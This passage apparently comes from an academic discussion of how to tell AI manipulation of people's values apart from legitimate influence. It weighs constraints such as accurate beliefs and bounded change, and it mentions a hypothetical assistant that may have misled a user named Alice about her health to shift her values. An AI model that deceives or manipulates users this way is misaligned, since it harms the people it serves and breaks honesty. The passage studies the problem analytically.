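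Besides these two constraints, Kanwal and Tran want changes in a person's values to rest on accurate beliefs and to stay within bounds. Requiring accurate beliefs could rule out what the assistant did to Alice if it misled her about her health. Someone would still have to set the bounds, and a limit on how far a system may change a person would restrict a good therapist as much as a manipulative one. In Carroll and colleagues' model, Bob and Diana change by the same amount, so no limit on the size of the change could protect Bob and still let the trainer help Diana.
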